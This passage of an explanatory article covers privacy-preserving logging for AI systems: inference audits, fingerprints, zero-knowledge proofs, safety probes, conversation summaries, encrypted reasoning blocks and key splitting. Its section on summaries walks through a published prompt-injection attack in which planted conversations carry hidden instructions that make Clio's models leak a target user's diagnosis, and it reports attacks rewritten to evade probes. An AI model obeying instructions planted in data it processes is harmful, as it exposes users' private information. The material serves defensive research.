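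5. The operator runs the full-precision model on the same question, makes it repeat the recorded choices, and measures how far the new scores are from the recorded ones. Without the forced choices, one different token could send the rest of the answer in another direction.
6. The operator returns the distribution of these distances, with a proof that it used the published model and the committed records.

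Rounding alone rarely causes large distances. With Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the provider used eight-bit numbers and to 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

A single audit can easily miss cheating. Across the models and question sets, it detected eight-bit rounding in as few as 1.3% of cases and a substituted model in at least 42%. Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests, none of which caused a false alarm. They calculate that 3,000 audits a day would have at least a 30% chance each day of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests.

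Recording the scores reduced the system's throughput by at most 1%. Producing the evidence for an audit took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the question. The prototype produced the evidence inside a protected area of a processor, so the auditor has to trust the hardware.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the records take up about 1 kB per token, roughly 250 times as much as the text, even for the largest open models. The operator can delete them after a set period if nobody asks for an audit. Until then they need the same protection as the text, because someone could use them to reproduce every choice the model made, including those in its reasoning trace. The operator should keep them in the sealed store and put only the 32-byte commitment in the log.

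Auditors make up their own questions, so routine audits don't expose any user's conversation, but they also provide no direct evidence about the answer this woman received. To get that evidence, she would have to request an audit of her own conversation before the operator deleted the records.

Other systems commit to more of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) records the computation in a Merkle tree and opens only randomly chosen paths. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the commitment and the data needed to check it take up 880 bytes for a 512-token answer, and creating them adds about 1% to the computing time.

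### Fingerprints that allow for rounding

An operator can instead store a short fingerprint that still matches when the hidden states differ slightly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) creates a fingerprint once every 32 tokens. It uses the 128 largest numbers in a last-layer hidden state because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.

Storing the 128 largest numbers with their positions would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores the 128 coefficients of a polynomial that passes through every pair of position and value, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points. This takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full hidden state. To check the record, a verifier recomputes the hidden state, finds its 128 largest numbers and calculates the polynomial's value at their positions. The check fails if more than 38 values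 have the wrong power of two, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding an instruction to the prompt produced at least 67. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, although Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing the same results. They could not reliably use it to tell eight-bit from 16-bit inference.

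Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, which multiplies the hidden state *a* by a random matrix *P* with far fewer rows than *a* has numbers:

*f* = *Pa*

This roughly preserves distances, so similar hidden states get similar fingerprints. The verifier computes its own fingerprint with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. Two output tokens were enough for near-perfect detection of a model rounded to four bits. Eight-bit rounding of the intermediate results that a model keeps for reuse was harder to detect. For near-perfect detection with Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. With a Qwen3 model running on different chips from the verifier's, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

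Both fingerprints confirm that a text and its hidden states match, but not that the model wrote the text. An operator could write a more cautious answer after the woman fell ill, run it through the model and produce a valid fingerprint for it. A commitment made that morning would rule this out.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model chose its words. Models usually add a random element to the choice, which the software generates from a starting number called a seed. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the software computes

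*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is the random number and *T* is a setting that controls how varied the output is. It then picks the token with the highest *z*. A verifier with the seed can repeat this for every token in the stored text. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Where one doesn't, the verifier measures how far its *z* fell below the highest. Text that the model didn't write would often fall short by a wide margin.

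| Method | What the operator keeps | Bytes per token | What it detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Scores or top choices at each step | About 1,000 | Substituted and eight-bit models, over many audits |
| TOPLOC | 128 numbers every 32 tokens | 8 | Different models, altered prompts, 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit |
| Activation-DiFR | A random projection of some hidden states | 0.3 to 7 in the tests above | Four-bit models, from two tokens |
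| Token-DiFR | The seed | Almost none | Four-bit models from 300 tokens; smaller changes from a few thousand |

Token-DiFR would suit an operator who already keeps the text. The seed should go in the sealed store too. It reveals nothing about the conversation on its own, but someone who had the weights and guessed the whole prompt could use it to regenerate at least the beginning of the answer.

### Why tolerance costs privacy

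A fingerprint that allows for rounding cannot protect its input in the way a cryptographic hash does:

1. A second run produces slightly different hidden states, so the fingerprint must match similar hidden states and reject very different ones.
2. Anyone with the model's weights can turn a guessed text into hidden states.
3. Anyone with both the weights and the fingerprint can therefore test guesses, and a near miss may show that they are getting closer.
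4. A cryptographic hash gives no sign that a guess was close.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the second half of step 3. If replacing one drug name with another changed the fingerprint as much as replacing the whole question, a nearly correct guess wouldn't help, and the attacker would have to run the model on every version. Ong and colleagues report that checking a record from a 13-billion-parameter model takes 81 milliseconds, so testing the 40 million versions of the woman's question would take one chip about 37 days. Testing them all against a plain hash would take 3 milliseconds. But if similar questions have similar fingerprints, an attacker could improve a guess in small steps, as vec2text does with embeddings.

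The fingerprints can also hold a lot of information. A TOPLOC record has 2,064 bits for every 32 tokens, while 544 bits, or 17 per token, are enough to identify them all. Activation-DiFR uses 0.31 bytes per token, or about 80 bits for 32 tokens, which is too few to encode an arbitrary text of that length. But 26 bits are enough to pick out one of 40 million known versions, so even this small fingerprint might be enough to confirm a guess.

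Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover text from a TOPLOC or DiFR fingerprint, so the risk of someone doing so is unknown. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of data. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examined image models that send only part of a hidden state to another machine. An attacker could reconstruct much of the image, including a person's identity, mainly from the positions of the numbers that were sent. TOPLOC stores such positions indirectly, in its polynomial. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) tested 256-bit codes made from text embeddings, where similar embeddings get similar codes. The codes leaked less than the full embeddings, and adding noise reduced the leakage further.

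An operator can avoid most of this risk by keeping the fingerprint in the sealed store and logging only a salted commitment to it. The verifier can still allow for rounding once the store is open. This puts the verifier at no disadvantage, since checking a fingerprint requires the text anyway.

### Proving the computation without repeating it

All of these fingerprints require the verifier to have the model's weights, which rules out most outsiders if the model is private. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. This piece of data shows a computation was done correctly without revealing chosen inputs, such as the weights. The operator publishes a commitment to the model once and can then prove that this model produced a particular answer.

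Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can produce proofs for about 110 tokens per second of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, more than 4,000 times the size of the text, and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

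Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and that its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random choices. Rounding is therefore a problem for this method too. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary run matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. An operator who wanted exact proofs would have to serve users the whole-number version.

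*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, instead proves randomly chosen parts of the ordinary computation and allows for rounding in each. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. A proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind mainly protect the operator's secrets. FlashProve hides the weights, and FlashProve-Next also hides the standing instructions and the reasoning trace. But the person checking either proof needs the woman's question and the answer. The system described in *Sable* (2026) isn't zero-knowledge, so its proofs could reveal information about the computation.

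Proving every answer would take far too much computation for most operators, but proving one disputed answer might be practical. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about 10 seconds to prove a conversation of 1,024 tokens, provided the operator had kept the conversation and served a model it can handle.

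## Labels, scores and summaries in place of content

A fingerprint can help identify which model produced an answer, but a safety team can't use it to judge whether the answer was dangerous. For that, the operator needs a derived signal, which is a label, score or summary that software computes from the content and the operator keeps in its place. The log entry for the woman's question already includes two, the probe scores for factual error and manipulation. The operator could also keep a topic label, a list of the concepts active in a hidden state, or a short written summary.

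### How much a signal can carry

A signal of *b* bits cannot convey more than *b* bits about the text. To see what this means for an attacker, suppose their best single guess at a text is right with probability *p*. The signal has at most 2^*b* possible values, so the attacker can prepare at most 2^*b* guesses, one for each value, and none of these is likelier than *p* to begin with. Averaged over all the values the signal might take, their chance of success is therefore at most

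2^*b* × *p*

If the 40 million versions of the woman's question are equally likely, a yes/no flag improves the attacker's chance from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 20 million at best. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and improves the chance to about 1 in 400,000 at best.

The table applies the same arithmetic to richer signals. At about 17 bits per token, her 16-token question amounts to about 272.

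| Signal | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes/no flag | 1 bit |
| One score for the conversation, to two decimals | Under 7 bits |
| One such score for each of 16 tokens | About 107 bits |
| A list of 50 active features out of 65,536 | About 586 bits |
| A written summary of 40 tokens | About 680 bits |

The figure for the feature list is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 items from 65,536. For a single hidden state, it is already more than twice the number of bits needed for the whole question.

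These numbers are capacities, not measurements of leakage. In a harmless conversation, nearly every token might score close to zero on a manipulation probe, and such scores convey very little. The storage format can also inflate the capacity. A score saved as a 32-bit number takes up nearly twice as many bits as the token itself requires, whether or not the extra digits mean anything. A large capacity is therefore only a reason to investigate, though a small one does guarantee that nobody can recover a long text from the signal alone.

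### When one bit is the most sensitive fact

Suppose 1% of an assistant's users write about self-harm, and the operator keeps a one-bit flag for each user that correctly records whether they do. By the measure above, the flag is almost useless to a snoop. Someone who guesses "no" for every user is right 99% of the time, and the flag raises this to 100%. On average it conveys about 0.08 bits per user.

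But that average covers 99 people about whom the snoop learns roughly what the snoop already assumed, and one person whose employer can now read the most sensitive fact in the record, even though the employer can't reconstruct what she wrote. The capacity bound protects the wording of a conversation but gives almost no protection to a rare attribute.

An operator therefore has to decide where to store each flag based on its subject, and a flag for self-harm or HIV belongs in the sealed store with the text. Other log fields can still reveal a sealed flag. For example, if the operator keeps content only from flagged conversations, a log entry that reads "content: in sealed store" shows that the conversation was flagged.

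### How a probe works and how often it is wrong

A probe is cheap because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. For a conversation of *n* tokens, with hidden states *x*₁ to *x*ₙ in one layer, the simplest kind computes

score = σ((*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n* + *c*)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in a hidden state, and *w*·*x* is the sum of each weight multiplied by its matching number. The constant *c* shifts this sum, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Developers run the model on texts that people have labelled and adjust *w* and *c* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Once in use, the software raises an alarm when a score passes a chosen threshold.

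*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over all tokens failed badly on prompts approaching a million tokens, because a short attack hidden in a lot of harmless code barely changes the average. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the text and an instruction to classify it.

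| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
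| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten to evade detection | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Kramár and colleagues also tried sending only the uncertain cases, 8% of them all, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. The language model has to read the text of those cases, but it can do so during the conversation, so the operator needn't store anything for it.

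Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. The percentages come from test sets, not live traffic. Cyberattacks are hard to detect because many legitimate security questions look like attacks.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces many wrong labels when attacks are rare. If a million requests included 1,000 attacks and otherwise resembled the short test prompts, the selected probe would catch about 914 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly seven out of eight flags would be wrong. If the log keeps flags but no text, a user who is wrongly flagged loses the best evidence against the flag.

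A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and measured an AUROC of 0.922. With its threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 positive cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases beforehand and so labels the result as insufficiently supported, but it shows that a probe can rank cases well and still miss every positive case at the threshold an operator has chosen.

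Gao also points out that an agent's monitor may be able to raise an alarm at many points during one task. If it checked 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would raise at least one false alarm on 64% of harmless tasks. A logged false-alarm rate can't be interpreted unless the log also records whether the rate is per step or per task.

### What to keep so that someone can check an old score

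An auditor who finds "manipulation 0.02" in entry 48,213 can't tell from the number alone whether the probe worked, or even whether 0.02 was low for that probe. Gao proposes that developers fix the details of a monitor in advance, including what it should detect, what it can see, when it runs and how they calibrated it. For a log, this suggests keeping:

- the exact probe, the layer it reads and its rule for combining tokens
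- the threshold in force at the time, and whether it applied to a message, a conversation or a whole task
- whether the probe ran before or after the user received the answer
- the data used to set the threshold, and the error rates on those data
- the model version and, in the sealed store, the full text

A probe's name isn't enough to identify it. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and found that the results could differ substantially, so two probes with the same name and training data may disagree. Keeping every old version is easy for the simplest design, whose weights take up about 8 kB for the Llama 3 model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

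The data used to set the threshold are harder to keep because they may include real users' conversations. Kramár and colleagues used traffic from which Google had removed personal information, along with synthetic conversations and prompts that security experts had selected and labelled. An operator could also keep the calibration scores and labels without the texts. An auditor could then check the threshold, but not whether the labels were correct.

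If the operator has deleted the woman's conversation, an auditor can still confirm which probe and threshold were in use and rerun the probe on the calibration texts, but can't recompute the 0.02.

### Lists of active features

Each probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces a more general record. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of them (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, so a list of those used for the woman's question might include "HIV", "painkillers" and "asking whether something is safe".

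Such a list can still expose private content. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the hidden state, so a list that includes each feature's strength is a shorter, approximate copy of that state. Leaving out the strengths removes some detail but still reveals the diagnosis. Logging the features' numbers instead of their names would help only while the dictionary stayed secret.

The names can also be wrong. A person or another model usually assigns them afterwards by looking at the texts in which a feature is most active. Šekrst and Geld note that a name can fit those texts well because it describes something that tends to occur alongside the feature's real trigger. A feature named "HIV" might respond to any chronic infection, and the log would then record a diagnosis the user doesn't have.

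### Summaries of many conversations

A safety team that wants to know how people use an assistant doesn't need a record of each person. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that summarises large numbers of conversations with its Claude models. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe four main steps:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model reads each conversation and writes down attributes such as the user's request, leaving out names and other identifying details.
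2. **Clustering.** The software computes an embedding of each description, groups similar ones and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations.
3. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group, with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and two sentences.
4. **Audit.** Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5 and accepts a rating of 3 or more.

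The finished summary might read "Users ask whether common painkillers are safe with long-term medication", which reveals nothing about the woman. But the description from step 1 might read "the user asks about taking ibuprofen with HIV drugs", which is as sensitive as her question. An operator of such a system should delete the individual descriptions and their embeddings once the summaries are finished.

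These protections depend on language models following instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues found a way to make the protections fail. Suppose a former partner knows the woman's age and one of her symptoms, and wants to find out her diagnosis. If the minimum group size is 50, the former partner submits 49 copies of a conversation that mentions the same age, sex and symptom, so that Clio groups them with hers. Hidden instructions in each copy tell the extracting model to copy the text without rewording it, and the summarising model to include the disease from the remaining conversation. Clio publishes the summary only if her conversation joins the group and brings it to 50; otherwise it drops the group as too small.

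The attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the target conversations and was almost never wrong when it reported one. The auditing model missed major leaks. Precision stayed high with 100,000 conversations in the system, but fewer of the targets were vulnerable.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with synthetic medical conversations mixed into real ones. Their attacker knew the minimum group size and had a list of possible diseases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that gives outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights. It also published some of the summaries and reported that outside testers could not identify any user or find a violation of its threat model (the list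 of attackers it set out to resist).

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the threat model leaves out researchers, or people they know, who plant conversations to read the results. They concede that attacking the live service might take millions of planted conversations, so the woman's former partner is unlikely to manage it. A well-funded group might succeed, and protection that depends on the cost of an attack weakens as automated accounts get cheaper.

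### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces Clio's instructions to language models with differential privacy. The system groups the conversations with a clustering method that adds noise, then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and passes the most frequent keywords to another language model. That model writes the summary from the keywords alone, so an attacker can't instruct it to repeat a conversation.

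The guarantee has the same form as the one for noisy embeddings, but it compares a collection of conversations with the same collection plus one more. The formula no longer includes distance, and its right-hand side gains a small allowance for failure, δ. With ε = 3, for example, and ignoring δ, any set of summaries would be at most about 20 times as likely with the woman's conversation as without it. The total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, group sizes and keyword counts. Writing the summaries adds nothing to ε, because processing the noisy results further can't weaken the protection.

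This limit holds however the language models behave and whatever the attacker already knows. But it covers a single conversation, and for a person with 30 conversations it is looser, with ε 30 times as large. It restricts what the published summaries reveal, but the operator's software still reads every conversation. A keyword list drawn from users' conversations without added noise could also expose a rare word.

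Urania loses detail because it can report only what its keywords express about groups large enough to pass the threshold. A new kind of harm that affects a dozen people would probably go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues report that Urania resisted a simple privacy attack better than a simplified version of Clio, which they built because Anthropic has not released the original's code. Neither system would help a court decide what the assistant told this particular woman.

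### Do written descriptions explain a hidden state?

For a single conversation, an operator might prefer to log a description of a hidden state, since an investigator could read it without knowing in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders learn to write such descriptions by having a second model rebuild the hidden state from them. Šekrst and Geld argue that this training rewards a description for identifying the hidden state, whether or not it correctly explains what that state does.

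Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description in which a hidden state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may need only the mention of "sorry" to rebuild the hidden state, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the result. To test such a claim, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. In an earlier experiment they cite, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

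*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides measurements that support part of Šekrst and Geld's philosophical case. The experiment used a published autoencoder for a Qwen model and 40 real conversations. For each conversation, the software turned the correct description and eight others back into hidden states and measured which came closest to the original. When the other eight described different conversations, the correct description was closer to the original in all 320 comparisons.

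Denamganaï then had another model rewrite each description with a single claim changed, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original description beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The altered descriptions still identified their own hidden state among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, against 95.0% for the originals. A description can evidently get an important detail wrong and still identify its source equally well.

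The study tested one autoencoder, and only on claims that a reader could check against the conversation. It also assumes that the tool's original descriptions were true, although such tools often produce false ones. If an original was wrong, it might have no advantage over its rival, which could explain some of the poor result. Claims about what a model intends, which an investigator would most want to rely on, remain untested.

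In an earlier experiment that Denamganaï cites, a similar tool's descriptions identified the correct hidden state from a larger pool of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The experimenter took this as evidence that the two models were working together, not that the descriptions were good, and simple probes classified the same hidden states more accurately. For a log, this accuracy also measures leakage. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so after allowing for the errors, the descriptions must have carried at least nine. Unlike the capacities in the table, this is a lower limit on what the descriptions revealed.

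If the log holds a salted commitment to the woman's prompt next to a description of the prompt's last hidden state, the salt no longer prevents an attacker who has the model and the autoencoder from testing guesses. The attacker could rebuild the hidden state from the description, run likely prompts through the model, and see which one produces the closest hidden state. Similar prompts may be hard to tell apart.

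Activation oracles answer questions about hidden states. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many of their apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers nearby text and paraphrases it. The oracle's answers were also often too vague to be proved wrong, and it made up details when pressed for specifics. An operator who logged an oracle's answer as an insight into the model's reasoning might be storing a paraphrase of the user's words.

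Better tools may make the descriptions more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, partly by using several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training could worsen some auditing results. More accurate descriptions would help an investigator but also reveal more about the user.

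Descriptions are safest in the sealed store, kept with the version of the tool that produced them. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the part that identifies a hidden state from the part that explains it, and marking any untested explanation as a hypothesis. An operator who keeps the text and the model doesn't need to save descriptions, because an investigator can generate them later if a case requires them, perhaps with a better tool.

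## Encrypted content and deletion by destroying keys

The sealed store holds the woman's conversation and the salts in encrypted form. Like a hash, encrypted text (called ciphertext) looks like a string of random characters, but it preserves far more of the original.

A ciphertext contains all of the original text and is about as long. Anyone who has the key, or can get someone else to decrypt it, can read the conversation. A hash, by contrast, is only a reference, and no key can turn it back into the text.

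### Reasoning that customers store but cannot read

Suppose the operator of the health assistant pays for a commercial model instead of running its own. When the woman sends a second message, the model works better if it also receives its earlier reasoning. The provider doesn't want to show that reasoning to customers, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. The provider may also have promised not to store anything.

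OpenAI has two ways to carry reasoning from one request to the next. By default, it stores each response for at least 30 days, according to its data rules, and the customer's next request can refer to the stored response by an identifier. If the customer has switched storage off, the response instead includes the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer keeps and sends back with the next request.

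Anthropic also returns encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block has a "signature" field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The readable text beside it is at most a summary, and many models leave it empty by default. An operator who logs complete responses therefore also logs the encrypted reasoning, possibly without realising it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from one customer's account in another's. He concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation.

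In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues decoded 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks that developers had posted online. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords. About 9% of the private items from real users' sessions appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions, and users may have deleted others from the visible text before posting it. Requests to clean up a conversation were a recurring cause, because the model's hidden reasoning listed the secrets it had to remove.

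The encryption gave little protection because the providers' systems would decrypt and process a block no matter who sent it.

### Tying a block to its context

Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to the place it came from:

- **User.** The provider includes the customer's account number in the block's tamper check. If another account sends the block, the check fails and the provider refuses to decrypt it.
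- **Session.** The check also covers a hash of the session number and the previous block, so a block taken out of its conversation no longer works.
- **Model.** The provider rejects blocks that a different model produced.
- **Old keys.** The provider stops accepting blocks made under the old keys, which protects those already published.

These checks also interfere with legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation or switching to a cheaper model halfway through. Retiring old keys breaks paused conversations, so Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which verified owners can exchange their old blocks for new ones. A more thorough fix is to return only a random identifier, but the provider then has to store the reasoning on its own servers.

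All the affected providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers' attacks then stopped working. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes changes that match much of the proposal. On four recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this helps keep a shared or leaked transcript from exposing its reasoning. On some models, Anthropic also checks that the conversation before the block is unchanged, mainly to stop competitors from extracting reasoning. For several models, this second check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic also restricts which models can read one another's blocks, and OpenAI allows reuse only within a model family.

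The conversation check has a useful side effect. If the operator removes the woman's diagnosis from an earlier message, Anthropic's system no longer accepts the reasoning blocks that came after that message. The operator then has to drop those blocks, which probably mention the diagnosis too.

Panfilov and colleagues still warn users not to treat encrypted blocks as confidential storage, since a model has to read the reasoning to use it. Encryption also leaves the length of the reasoning visible. Matthew Green could work out a secret number in a prompt, one bit at a time, from how much the model reasoned about it. An operator can reduce this risk in its own store by padding records to a few standard sizes.

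### One key per record

An operator that runs its own sealed store can encrypt each conversation's text and salts with a separate random 256-bit key. The keys belong in a different system with different administrators, so that someone who copies only one of the two systems can't read the conversations. A million keys take up only 32 MB.

Many systems encrypt the record keys with a master key, which engineers call wrapping. OpenAI offers business customers a version of this in which OpenAI generates the keys that encrypt their data, but the master key stays in the customer's own key system. OpenAI's software can unwrap a key only through that system, so the customer can cut off access by withdrawing permission.

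### Splitting a key three ways

Whoever controls a key can open the record, lose the key or destroy it. To avoid relying on one party, the operator can split each key among itself, an independent custodian and the woman, so that any two can rebuild it but one alone learns nothing. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. It encodes the key in a straight line and gives each party one point on that line, since two points determine a line but one does not.

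Suppose the key is 25. The software picks a random slope, say 40, and computes

*f*(*x*) = 25 + 40*x*

with numbers that wrap around at 101, so that 100 is followed by 0. The operator gets *f*(1) = 65. The custodian gets *f*(2) = 105 − 101 = 4, and the woman gets *f*(3) = 145 − 101 = 44. The software then deletes the key and the slope.

The woman and the custodian can open the record by working out the key from their two numbers. The line rises from 4 to 44 in one step, so its slope is 40. Two steps back from the custodian's 4 is 4 − 80 = −76, and adding 101 gives the key, 25. The operator and the custodian can do the same. Their line goes from 65 to 4, a change of −61, which becomes 40 after adding 101. One step back from 65 is again 25.

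By itself, the operator knows only that the line passes through 65. The key could be 0 with a slope of 65, or 1 with a slope of 64. Every possible key fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so no amount of computing power would help the operator find the key. A real system does the same with numbers of about 77 digits.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking their share and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

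| Arrangement | Chance that outsiders get the key | Chance that nobody can open the record |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, both needed | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.725% | 0.725% |

The benefit disappears if the same cloud company stores all three shares, because one break-in could expose them all. The woman also has no veto, since the operator and the custodian can open the record without her. Requiring her share every time would give her a veto, but the record would be lost if she lost her phone.

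The holders should split each record's key as well as the master key. Otherwise they would have to rebuild the master key to open one record, and whoever rebuilt it could open all the others.

### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Deleting a conversation normally means finding every copy, including those on backup tapes. If all the copies are encrypted under one record key, destroying that key makes them unreadable at once. Anyone who wanted to read them would have to search about 10^77 possible keys. The salts are in the same ciphertext, so the commitments in the log also lose their link to the woman's words. (Whether the law accepts this as erasure is a separate question.)

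**Backups.** Deletion is complete only when the key is gone from the backups too. Suppose the woman asks for deletion on 20 October and the operator destroys her key that day, but keeps each nightly backup of its keys for 30 days. The backup from 19 October still contains her key until 18 November. Restoring a backup also brings back destroyed keys, so the operator needs a list of which keys to destroy again. It can't stop backing up the keys, because losing them would make every conversation permanently unreadable.

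Wrapped keys need the same care, because the master key can still open a record if a backup contains both the ciphertext and the wrapped record key. Destroying the master key would prevent this, but it would also make everyone else's records unreadable.

Destroying the official key doesn't remove copies of the key or the text that someone may have saved after opening the record. The operator also can't prove that no copy exists. Special hardware can generate keys and block their export, but outsiders then have to trust the hardware.

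If the key is split, the woman and the custodian can make the record unreadable by destroying their shares, even if the operator secretly keeps its own. If only one holder destroys a share, the other two can still open the record. Deletion also works only if the operator's software, which handled the text and the whole key when it created the record, kept neither.

**Future decryption.** An attacker could copy the ciphertext today and wait for better technology. Good encryption with a 256-bit key should hold up, since even a large quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps with the best known general search method. The wrapping may be weaker, because some systems wrap keys with RSA, an older public-key method that such a computer could break. The attacker could then recover the record key from its wrapped copy, even if the operator had destroyed the RSA private key years before. Programming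 mistakes and poor random numbers are also a risk, and nobody can fix the encryption of a copy an attacker already has.

The operator should therefore delete the ciphertext as well, as the backups expire.

An operator can't delete a provider's encrypted reasoning blocks by destroying the key, because it doesn't have the key. It can only delete its own copies of the blocks. A provider that retires a key but keeps a copy of that key can still decrypt the blocks.

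### Who should hold the content

With encrypted reasoning blocks, the customer has the ciphertext and the provider has the key. With OpenAI's customer-held master keys, the roles are reversed. In both cases, opening the stored record takes both parties, so either one can prevent its use as evidence.

For prompts and answers, the usual arrangement gives the provider more control. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days' retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

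Providers want this content because some misuse is visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key the customer controls. Automated systems search it for patterns, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal.

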